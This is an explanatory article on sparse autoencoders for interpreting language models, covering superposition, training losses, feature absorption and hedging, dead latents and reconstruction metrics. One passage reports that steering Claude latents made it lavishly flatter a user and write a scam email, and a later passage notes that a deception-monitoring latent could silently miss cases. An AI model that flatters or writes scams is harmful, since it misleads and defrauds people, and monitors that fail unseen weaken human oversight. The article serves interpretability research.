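# Evaluating sparse autoencoders, and whether interpretability researchers adopted them too early

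## What sparse autoencoders do and what was claimed for them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components from a long list. Researchers hope that each component stands for something a person could name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a trained network's internal parts to explain how it computes its outputs. It became one of the field's main tools after 2023, largely through work at the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers now disagree about how well it works, partly because they wanted it to do different things.

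### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called activations. Each list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. The model transforms these vectors layer by layer and uses the final result to predict the next token. Researchers can record every activation exactly, but the numbers have no labels to show what they represent.

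Studying a model's activations one neuron at a time often reveals little about what the model is processing, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. A neuron is a single entry in the activation vector at certain layers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic paper that did much to popularise SAEs, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older image model, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

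The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. It starts from the idea that a model represents a property of its input as a direction in activation space, so that the further the vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A property that the model itself represents in this way is a feature. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for a great many more that are almost at right angles. According to the hypothesis, models exploit this and store more features than they have dimensions. The price is interference, since reading off one feature picks up a little of the others. The model can afford it as long as few features are present at once, and text is like that: a passage of Hebrew seldom contains a DNA sequence. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*,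 write the hypothesis as an equation:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is the activation vector, the f's are the feature directions, m is much larger than n, and nearly all of the a's are zero for any given input. A single neuron overlaps with many of the f's, which would explain its mixed responses.

Superposition need not be the only cause of polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models in which neurons fired one at a time, which rules superposition out, and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy case. Suppose four equally common features never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average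 loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. The team gave up on training models without polysemantic neurons and turned to decomposing ordinary models after training.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Finding unknown directions from data that are sparse sums of them is an old problem called dictionary learning. An SAE is a cheap approximate method for it. The standard version has two steps:

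z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset b from the activation vector x, multiplies by a matrix E, adds another offset c, and applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result z has one entry for each unit of the SAE. These units are called latents, and a latent fires when its entry is above zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original vector. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and each latent that fires adds its own direction, scaled by its entry in z. The set of these directions is called the dictionary.

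Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a large number of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total strength of the latents that fire, and λ sets its weight. Training also has to hold the length of each decoder direction at one, or account for it in some other way, because making the latents weaker and the directions longer would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

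A small example shows how the two terms of the loss are calculated. The activations have two dimensions, and the SAE has three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The rows of E are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (1, 1), b is zero, and c is (0, 0, −1). For the input x = (1.2, 1.6), the encoder computes −0.4, −0.8 and 1.8 before the ReLU, so only the third latent fires, with strength 1.8. The decoder returns 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 1.44). The squared error is 0.04 and, with λ = 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, so the loss is 0.76.

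Two other answers would have rebuilt x exactly. The first two latents could have fired at 1.2 and 1.6, for a loss of 1.12, or the third could have fired at its full strength of 2, for a loss of 0.80. So the penalty favours one latent over two, as intended, but it also favours a latent that is slightly too weak. In the Google DeepMind paper *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues treat this second effect, known as shrinkage, as a defect. Researchers use the L1 penalty as a substitute for limiting the number of active latents directly, because that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training.

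Researchers describe a trained SAE with two figures, L0 and explained variance. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, so a perfect SAE scores one and an SAE that does no better than always returning the mean scores zero. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's team trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Each had an L0 below 300 and an explained variance of at least 65 percent.

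### Other ways to keep the latents sparse

Later designs mostly change the rule for when latents activate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues split the encoder into two parts, one that selects which latents are active and one that sets their strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first part. These Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, set values below it to zero, and leave values above it unchanged.

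TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents on each input, which fixes L0 in advance. BatchTopK instead keeps an average of k latents per input across a batch, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. When inputs are later processed one at a time, it uses a threshold estimated during training. Matryoshka SAEs arrange the latents in nested groups, each of which must reconstruct the activations by itself. This pushes general patterns into the smallest group and leaves detail to the latents added in larger groups.

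Reconstruction quality alone is not enough to choose among these. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but had mixed results against JumpReLU when researchers measured how much each damaged a model's predictions.

### Three claims

The founding papers claim, often in the same paragraph, that SAE latents match the model's own features, that people can understand the latents, and that the latents are useful for practical work. These claims are hard to distinguish because most papers, like Templeton and colleagues' paper, call the latents "features". Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the same word, but add that their features are "not necessarily interpretable". As a result, "we found a deception feature" sounds like a discovery about the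 model, when strictly the researchers have found a latent that fires on text about deception.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) make the most direct claim that learned features match the network's own. They assume that activations are sparse sums of "unknown, ground truth network features" and aim for a dictionary with a direction approximately equal to each one. They conclude in the abstract that "it is possible to resolve superposition in language models". Bricken and colleagues are more guarded, taking "an agnostic position" on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

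They do offer some evidence. They trained two small models that differed only in their random starting weights, fitted a dictionary to each, and matched each latent to its closest counterpart in the other dictionary. The median correlation between counterparts was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. Both models were trained on the same text, which may explain some of this agreement. A further argument avoids this problem. SAE training never uses a latent's effect on the model's output, so when removing an Arabic-script latent makes the model worse at predicting Arabic script, the link must come from the model. This is a fair argument that the model uses the direction, but it leaves open whether the direction is one of the model's own units, or a blend or fragment of several.

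The claim about understanding had stronger support from the start. Bricken and colleagues say their most important claim is that dictionary learning extracts features "significantly more monosemantic than neurons". One author scored latents and neurons, without knowing which was which, for how well a single explanation fitted their behaviour. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis. The median latent scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The sample was small, with 162 latents and neurons in total.

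Cunningham and colleagues scored latents automatically. A language model writes a description of a latent from examples of text that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will activate on other text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Latents scored higher than neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, though only slightly higher in the final layer. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so "highly interpretable" is a better description of how latents compare with these alternatives than of every individual latent.

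The claims about usefulness in the early papers were mostly hopes. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the method may enable "greater model transparency and steerability", and mentioned the distant goal of listing all of a model's features to guarantee that it will not deceive. Bricken and colleagues imagined monitoring a network for particular features. Templeton and colleagues went further and steered a commercial model. When they set a latent for sycophantic praise to five times its maximum, Claude's reply lavishly congratulated a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". When they turned up another latent, Claude wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. They also advised readers "not to read too much into the mere existence of such features", since a model can represent lying without lying.

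Such demonstrations do not compare SAEs with other methods. The usual alternative is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one chosen property from a model's activations. Templeton and colleagues argue that probes need a purpose-built dataset for each concept, whereas an SAE, once trained, supplies millions of candidate directions that a researcher can search with a few prompts. An SAE can also reveal distinctions that nobody thought to label. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responds specifically to ordinary text encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Neither advantage shows that an SAE does better than a probe once the researcher knows what to look for.

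Evidence for one of the three claims is weak evidence for the others. Lamsiyah and colleagues make similar distinctions, but they divide the claim about matching into whether the SAE recovers the right structure and whether an explanation built on it identifies computations that the model performs. They use an experiment by Makelov and colleagues to show how far usefulness can diverge from both. A direction in activation space can combine a part that tracks a concept but has no effect on the output with a part that affects the output but is normally inactive. Editing along this direction changes the model's answer through a route that the model did not use before the edit, so the obvious explanation of why the edit works is false.

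### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can grade an image classifier against labels that people have already given, but they have no such labels for checking whether an SAE's features match a language model's. The model's features, if it has any, emerge from training on text, and no engineer chose them or wrote them down. They are the f's in the equation for superposition, which the SAE is supposed to find.

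Accurate reconstruction doesn't show which properties the model stored. In the worked example, the third direction at strength 2 gives the activation vector (1.2, 1.6), and so do the first two directions at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. Training favors the first description because it has a lower sparsity penalty, but the vector would be the same whether the model had stored one property or two.

A single correct list of features may not exist. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some features may be continuous families with no definite number of separate directions, in which case it makes little sense to ask how many features there are. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no kink to mark a natural stopping point. They take this as some evidence against a unique decomposition, but say that confirming it would require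 many more experiments.

Researchers therefore rely on proxy metrics, which are scores they can compute and hope will track what they cannot observe. Bricken and colleagues tried to build one from information theory that would favour the dictionary describing the data most compactly, but its results did not match their own judgement of which latents made sense. Instead, they inspected latents by hand, counted how often each one fired, measured reconstruction error and tested on toy models with known features. They described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent. Templeton and colleagues, working with a far larger model, used the training loss as their guide but admitted that they "lack a gold-standard method" for judging a dictionary. In the abstract of the version they posted in 2026, they still write that they lack rigorous ways to test whether their features "faithfully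 capture model computations".

With artificial data, researchers can check an SAE's features against the true ones, because the experimenter picks the feature directions before generating the activations. If an SAE doesn't recover those features, it has failed at its stated task under known conditions. Success shows that it can recover features from data built to fit the superposition hypothesis, but it is not known how closely a real language model fits that hypothesis.

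## Why the training objective can favour wrong features

Experiments with artificial data show that an SAE can miss the true features even when the data fit the superposition hypothesis exactly. This happens because a dictionary that mixes features together can have a lower loss than the correct dictionary. When it does, more data or longer training will not fix the mistake.

### Splitting and absorption

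Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE replaces one general latent with several specific ones. For example, one SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has a latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L", but none for the letter in general. This kind of splitting is often harmless, since both latents are easy to find and a researcher may want either level of detail.

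Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general latent remains, but it stops firing on cases that a more specific latent now covers. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a new latent fired on that name alone. Anyone who looked only at the words that activated the general latent would still label it "female words".

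A small calculation shows why the loss rewards this. Let p be a parent feature, "begins with S", and c a child feature, "the word *short*". Both are unit vectors, orthogonal to each other, and the child never occurs without the parent. The activation is therefore p for most words that begin with S and p + c for "short".

The correct dictionary has one latent for p and one for c. On "short", both fire at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2 and L0 is 2. If the child's direction is replaced with the merged direction (p + c)/√2, which also has length one, that latent alone can reconstruct p + c by firing at strength √2, or about 1.41. L1 then falls to 1.41 and L0 to 1. The parent latent must not fire on "short", or the reconstruction would contain p twice. Giving the parent an encoder row of p − c prevents this, because the row gives 1 on the input p and 0 on the input p + c.

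Both dictionaries rebuild every input perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. If the parent occurs alone in 20 percent of inputs and with the child in 5 percent, the average L1 is 0.30 for the correct dictionary and 0.27 for the merged one. The merged dictionary therefore has the lower loss, even though its "begins with S" latent fails to fire on a word that begins with S.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove this for a continuous range of dictionaries between the two extremes. A number δ, from 0 to 1, sets the degree of absorption:

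parent latent: encoder p − δc, decoder p

child latent: encoder c, decoder c + δp

On the input p, the parent latent fires at 1 and the child latent at 0. On p + c, they fire at 1 − δ and 1, and the decoder returns (1 − δ)p + (c + δp). This equals p + c, so the reconstruction error is zero for every δ. The average L1 is P(both) × (2 − δ) + P(parent alone). If the child sometimes occurs, this falls as δ rises, so full absorption (δ = 1) gives the lowest loss in the range.

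In the proof, the merged direction can grow longer than one, so its L1 on "short" falls to 1 rather than 1.41. The conclusion also holds if the direction's length is fixed at one, because the L1 is then (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ increases. A more important limit is that the proof compares dictionaries within one family and does not show that training will find the one at the end of that family.

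Toy experiments by Chanin and colleagues suggest that training does produce absorption. They trained an SAE with four latents on data generated from four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent latent stopped firing on cases where both were present. Looser relationships caused partial absorption. When the child appeared with the parent 95 percent of the time and alone otherwise, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on the shared cases.

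### Absorption in a spelling task

To look for absorption in real language models, Chanin and colleagues needed a property with a known answer for every input, so they chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They recorded the activations at that word and trained linear probes to identify its first letter. Then they searched SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the latents closest to each probe. These SAEs came from Gemma Scope, an open set from Google DeepMind.

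No SAE matched the probes. In the sparsest SAEs, the letter latents seldom fired on words with the wrong letter but missed many with the right one. In SAEs with a high L0, they fired on more of the right words but also on many wrong ones.

One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector for words that begin with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S words it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", where a latent for forms of that word fired instead. The second latent's direction overlapped with the S probe only about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

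The team then tested whether the model relied on that contribution by ablating latents, which means setting them to zero. Ablating the "short" latent affected the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when the team first removed the S component from the latent's direction, so the model was using the S information that the latent had absorbed.

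To count such cases automatically, they first identified the latents a letter might have been split across by adding latents to a small classifier for as long as each new one raised its F1 by more than 0.03. Next, they collected words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents fired. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent affected the model's answer more than the runner-up did by at least 1.0, and its direction overlapped with the probe by more than 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigned to the letter.

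They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose as SAEs became wider or sparser, and showed no clear pattern across layers. Bussmann and colleagues later measured a rate of 0.49 on the same task for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. They used SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs whose absorption score measures each latent's contribution to the probe directly, rather than by ablation (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*).

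The original method probably undercounts absorption in spelling, because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, where the model has already copied the letter information to a later position in the text. But spelling is an unusually good place to find absorption, because a word always determines its first letter. Few other properties have such a strict hierarchy, so a rate of 0.49 for first letters is a poor guide to the rate for a property such as sarcasm.

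### Too few latents

Absorption gets worse in wider SAEs, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that training narrower ones produces a different error. Feature hedging occurs when an SAE has no latent available for a feature and mixes part of that feature into the latent for a related one.

Suppose the SAE has a single latent, the parent occurs alone in 30 percent of inputs, and parent and child occur together in 10 percent. A latent that points exactly along p reconstructs the first group perfectly and misses c in the second, for an average squared error of 0.10. If the latent is tilted to 0.96p + 0.28c, the error on p alone rises from 0 to 0.08, but the error on p + c falls from 1 to 0.46. The average drops to about 0.07, so training favours the tilted latent, although it no longer represents either feature by itself.

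Hedging reduces the reconstruction term of the loss, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. In toy experiments on parent and child features, a higher sparsity penalty did not prevent hedging. A higher penalty did help when two features were only loosely correlated, because a latent that mixes them fires on extra inputs, which increases the penalty. When one feature made the other less likely, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, and a higher penalty again made no difference.

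To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it on another 250 million tokens. For comparison, they trained a copy without the new latents on the same tokens. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old latents' directions should shift along those of the new ones. The team measured this shift and subtracted the shift expected along random directions. They tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it never reached zero.

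In one experiment, a single latent added to an SAE came to fire on references to CSS stylesheets in web code. The existing latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was one for "rel", the HTML attribute that usually introduces such references. This fits the hedging explanation well. However, the experiments cover only small models and SAEs far narrower than the 34-million-latent SAE that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They also measure how much the latents' directions move, not how much worse the original latents were for any particular purpose.

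### The wrong number of active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, set by how many features are present in an average input. Researchers usually treat the choice as a matter of preference, since a lower L0 gives simpler descriptions and a higher one gives better reconstructions.

Their first experiment used five features, each present in 40 percent of inputs, so inputs contained two features on average. One feature was correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. They then started a second SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the four features each gained a component of the fifth, with the same sign as the correlation. This mixing did not occur when the features were uncorrelated.

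They also prove that, for a simplified SAE, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error when L0 is too low. Suppose two features are present at strengths a and b, but only the first one's latent can fire. Tilting that latent towards the second feature by a small amount ε reduces the squared error on these inputs by about 2εab, and increases it on other inputs by at most an amount proportional to ε². When ε is small enough, the decrease is larger than the increase, so gradient descent will move away from the correct dictionary.

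The proof does not explain the negative mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed in their experiments, although they describe the two as consistent. Because feature strengths are positive, the proof always implies a tilt towards the other feature, even when the two features are uncorrelated or rarely occur together. It assumes an SAE without the learned offsets that SAEs normally have, which may account for the difference.

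A larger experiment with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, shows how misleading reconstruction error can be. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, although all its latents were affected by mixing. An SAE built from the true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the correct SAE would look worse. With L0 set to 18, some latents were also mixed, but many others were still correct.

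Nobody knows the true L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the average overlap between pairs of decoder directions, since latents that share a mixed-in feature point in more similar directions. In the toy data, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimate a correct L0 of around 200 to 250, whereas most of the open SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. SAEs with an L0 near the estimate also did best when they trained classifiers on a few latents to detect labelled properties.

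That agreement is encouraging, but the estimate is rough. In another layer of the same model, the overlap barely changes across a wide range of L0, and the researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so a single correct value may not exist. The spelling experiment also suggests this, since the cleanest first-letter latents in Gemma Scope appeared at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in earlier layers and 50 to 100 in later ones, well below 200.

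### When a sparse description is unique

Mathematicians were studying sparse descriptions long before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso relate their work to a 2003 theorem by David Donoho and Michael Elad, which concerns a dictionary that is already known. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two of its directions. If a vector has an exact description that uses k directions, and

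k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

then no other description of it is as sparse. The dictionary in the previous section's worked example had the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Its largest overlap is 0.8, so the limit is 1.125 and the theorem covers only descriptions with one direction. It confirms that a single latent is the sparsest way to write (1.2, 1.6), but not that the model stored one property there and not two.

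The limit is also strict for dictionaries of realistic size. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.02. Even if no pair overlapped by more than that, the theorem would cover at most 25 active features, far fewer than the roughly 200 estimated for Gemma-2-2B. A description with more active features may still be unique, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

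Finding an unknown dictionary is a harder problem. Spielman, Wang and Wright showed in 2012 that efficient algorithms can exactly recover a dictionary with as many directions as the space has dimensions, but superposition requires more directions than that. For these larger dictionaries, Wu and Yu showed in 2018 that the true dictionary can be a local optimum of an L1 objective when the number of active features is up to the order of 1/μ². This limit is much looser, but the objective may have other local optima.

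Recovery results of this kind typically assume that features turn on roughly independently, but "short" and "begins with S" do not. In the absorption example, the merged dictionary gives sparser descriptions than the true one, so a perfect algorithm for finding the sparsest dictionary would return the wrong features. Uniqueness theorems can prove that there is only one sparsest dictionary, but not that the model uses it.

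### Nested dictionaries as a remedy

If the loss causes absorption, changing the loss might prevent it. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced for this purpose, add up the reconstruction errors of their nested groups:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the first and smallest group of latents, x̂₂ uses that group and the next, and x̂ₙ uses all of them. Some versions also apply an L1 penalty at each level.

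Suppose the smallest group contains the parent latent, "begins with S", but not the latent for "short". If the parent latent does not fire on p + c, this group reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If it fires at strength 1, the error is 1. With an L1 penalty at both levels and λ = 0.4, absorption would reduce the penalties by about 0.63 but increase the reconstruction error by 1, so it no longer lowers the total loss.

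Matryoshka SAEs worked well on the spelling task. Bussmann and colleagues trained them on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest with 2,048. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also needed only one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. In the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a separate latent for the name "Lily", but its general latent for female words still fired on the name.

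However, explained variance fell from 72 to 70 percent at that L0, and training took about 50 percent longer. A small loss in reconstruction would be expected if the ordinary SAE's advantage came partly from absorption.

Hedging is a more serious drawback. The smallest group in a Matryoshka SAE acts like a very narrow SAE, and it can lower its error by mixing some of a missing child feature into the parent latent. Chanin and colleagues therefore describe Matryoshka SAEs as reducing absorption but increasing hedging. Absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds some, so they tried weighting the inner groups less heavily to make the two errors cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, reducing the weight by a quarter at each step inwards improved several measures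 over both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. But they showed that one set of weights cannot always balance the two errors for every feature at once.

Other researchers are still looking for better solutions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses synthetic features arranged in a hierarchy to test an SAE based on matching pursuit, which selects directions one after another. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that an SAE learns the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

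Bussmann and colleagues conclude that such failures are "not fundamental limitations" but products of short-sighted training objectives. The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is good evidence that they are right about absorption, but weaker evidence about SAEs in general, because the nested loss adds an assumption that the features worth learning first are the ones that help most with reconstruction. A rare but important general concept might be left out of the inner groups.

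### How often the failures matter

The proofs show which solutions the loss favours when features have a certain structure, but not how common that structure is inside a language model. Counting parent and child features would require a list of the true features, which researchers don't have. The strength of the incentive also varies. In the absorption example, absorbing the child lowers the average loss by about 0.59λ times the child's frequency, so the effect is tiny for a child that appears once in 100,000 tokens. Whether training absorbs such a child may depend on the optimiser, the amount of data and competition from other features, none of which the proof includes.

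The harm from absorption also depends on how the SAE is used. Absorption leaves the reconstruction intact, so a researcher browsing an SAE for unexpected topics may lose little. It is a bigger problem for someone who relies on one latent to detect deception, because that latent could work in every test and then fail to activate on a case that another latent has absorbed. Chanin and colleagues raise this concern about monitoring for bias and deceptive behaviour, but they measured absorption in spelling.

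Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than simpler methods trained with labels. This is plausible, but their experiments do not separate hedging from other possible causes. For example, some of a model's features may not be single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave such features out of their analysis, and mention earlier work that found concepts arranged in circles.

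## Dead latents and reconstruction gaps

Researchers can find two faults in a trained SAE without knowing the model's true features. Some latents may be dead, meaning they never fire, and the reconstructions may leave out information the model uses. Better training methods have nearly eliminated dead latents in SAEs of moderate size. A reconstruction gap remains, and part of it has hardly shrunk as dictionaries have grown.

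### Why latents die

A dead latent is one that never, or almost never, fires. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2 percent of latents were dead in their SAE with 1 million latents, 35 percent in the one with 4 million, and 65 percent in the one with 34 million. The largest SAE therefore had about 12 million working latents and the middle one about 2.7 million, so the largest had eight times as many latents in total but only about four times as many working ones.

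The loss explains how a latent can fall silent. Suppose that a latent has a decoder direction d of length one and fires at strength z, and let r be the part of the activation that the other latents leave unexplained. The latent then changes the loss by

z² − 2z(d·r) + λz

which is lowest at z = d·r − λ/2. (In the earlier worked example, this is why the best strength was 1.8 and not 2.) If d·r is smaller than λ/2, the latent adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error, and training pushes its strength towards zero.

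Once a latent no longer fires on any input, the standard loss can't make it fire again. Its input to the ReLU is always negative, so small changes to its encoder weights don't affect the loss, and gradient descent doesn't update those weights. Its decoder direction also stops changing, because the SAE multiplies it by the latent's activation, which is zero. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but a latent that is never among the k strongest still gets no gradient. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) investigates extreme outliers in the model's activations as another possible cause of dead latents.

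Dead latents use memory and computation during training and add nothing to the reconstruction. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that when they trained SAEs without measures to prevent dead latents, up to 90 percent of the latents died and the reconstruction error was substantially higher. But some apparently dead latents may just fire rarely. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens on average has about a 37 percent chance of not firing in a sample of that size.

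### Resampling and auxiliary losses

The first common remedy was resampling. Bricken and colleagues periodically gave dead latents new weights that pointed them towards inputs the SAE reconstructed badly. Anthropic later proposed "ghost grads", an extra loss term that gives dead latents a gradient. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to replicate this in 2024, ghost grads did worse than resampling. Multiplying the extra term by the proportion of dead latents made the two methods comparable, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch.

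Gao and colleagues used a similar extra term, called an auxiliary loss. Their earlier preprint, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), gives the details. Let e = x − x̂ be the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and let ê be an attempt to reconstruct e with dead latents alone, usually the 512 that respond most strongly. The full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

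with α usually set to 1/32. A dead latent that could help to explain the error now receives a gradient in that direction. The extra term adds only about 10 percent to the cost of training.

The team also started each latent with its encoder and decoder pointing in the same direction. Each latent then begins by responding to inputs that contain the direction it adds, which makes it more likely to be useful from the start. In tests on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, these two changes together accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. With both, only 7 percent of latents were dead in the team's 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4. That leaves about 15 million working latents, more than in Anthropic's SAE, which had 34 million latents in total, though the two SAEs were trained on different models.

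### How far newer methods solve the problem

Korznikov and colleagues report that only 0.1 percent of the latents in their trained SAEs were dead. They used a stricter test than Anthropic, counting a latent as dead if it fired less than once per million tokens. But their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents, about 450 times fewer than Anthropic's largest, and even Anthropic's SAE with 1 million latents had only 2 percent dead. The result is good evidence that dead latents are no longer a serious problem at the sizes most researchers use, but weaker evidence about SAEs with tens of millions of latents.

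A low rate of dead latents is also poor evidence that the latents learned anything. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random weights throughout training, only 1 percent of latents died.

Very sparse SAEs can still have many dead latents. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies SAEs to medical search, using vectors that summarise whole texts. On vectors from Google's Gemini, 29 percent of 9,216 latents died when the SAE used 64 latents per text, compared with 4 percent when it used 256. Adding an auxiliary loss cut the 29 percent to an average of 0.4 percent over three training runs, though the runs varied a lot (the 95 percent confidence interval was ±1.3 percentage points).

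More data does not always revive every dead latent. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), dead latents took much longer to revive in the sparser SAEs despite an auxiliary loss, and in some SAEs they never all revived.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial data by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, shows a similar problem at an L0 of 15. Dead latents increased in BatchTopK SAEs, and more so in Matryoshka SAEs. Many of these latents fired occasionally, but far too rarely to count as alive during training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution. Adapting the auxiliary loss to the nested groups reduced the number of dead latents, so at least part of the problem came from the training method.

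### Measuring the reconstruction gap

Explained variance treats errors of the same size equally, whether or not the model uses the information they distort. To address this, researchers also run the model on ordinary text, replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, run the remaining layers on those, and measure how much the model's prediction loss rises. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

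Many papers convert the rise into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, Lₛ is its loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and L₀ is its loss when every activation at that layer is set to zero. If these are 2, 2.5 and 12, the SAE recovers 95 percent of the loss, even though the rise of 0.5 means that the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by 39 percent. The recovered share is high because setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

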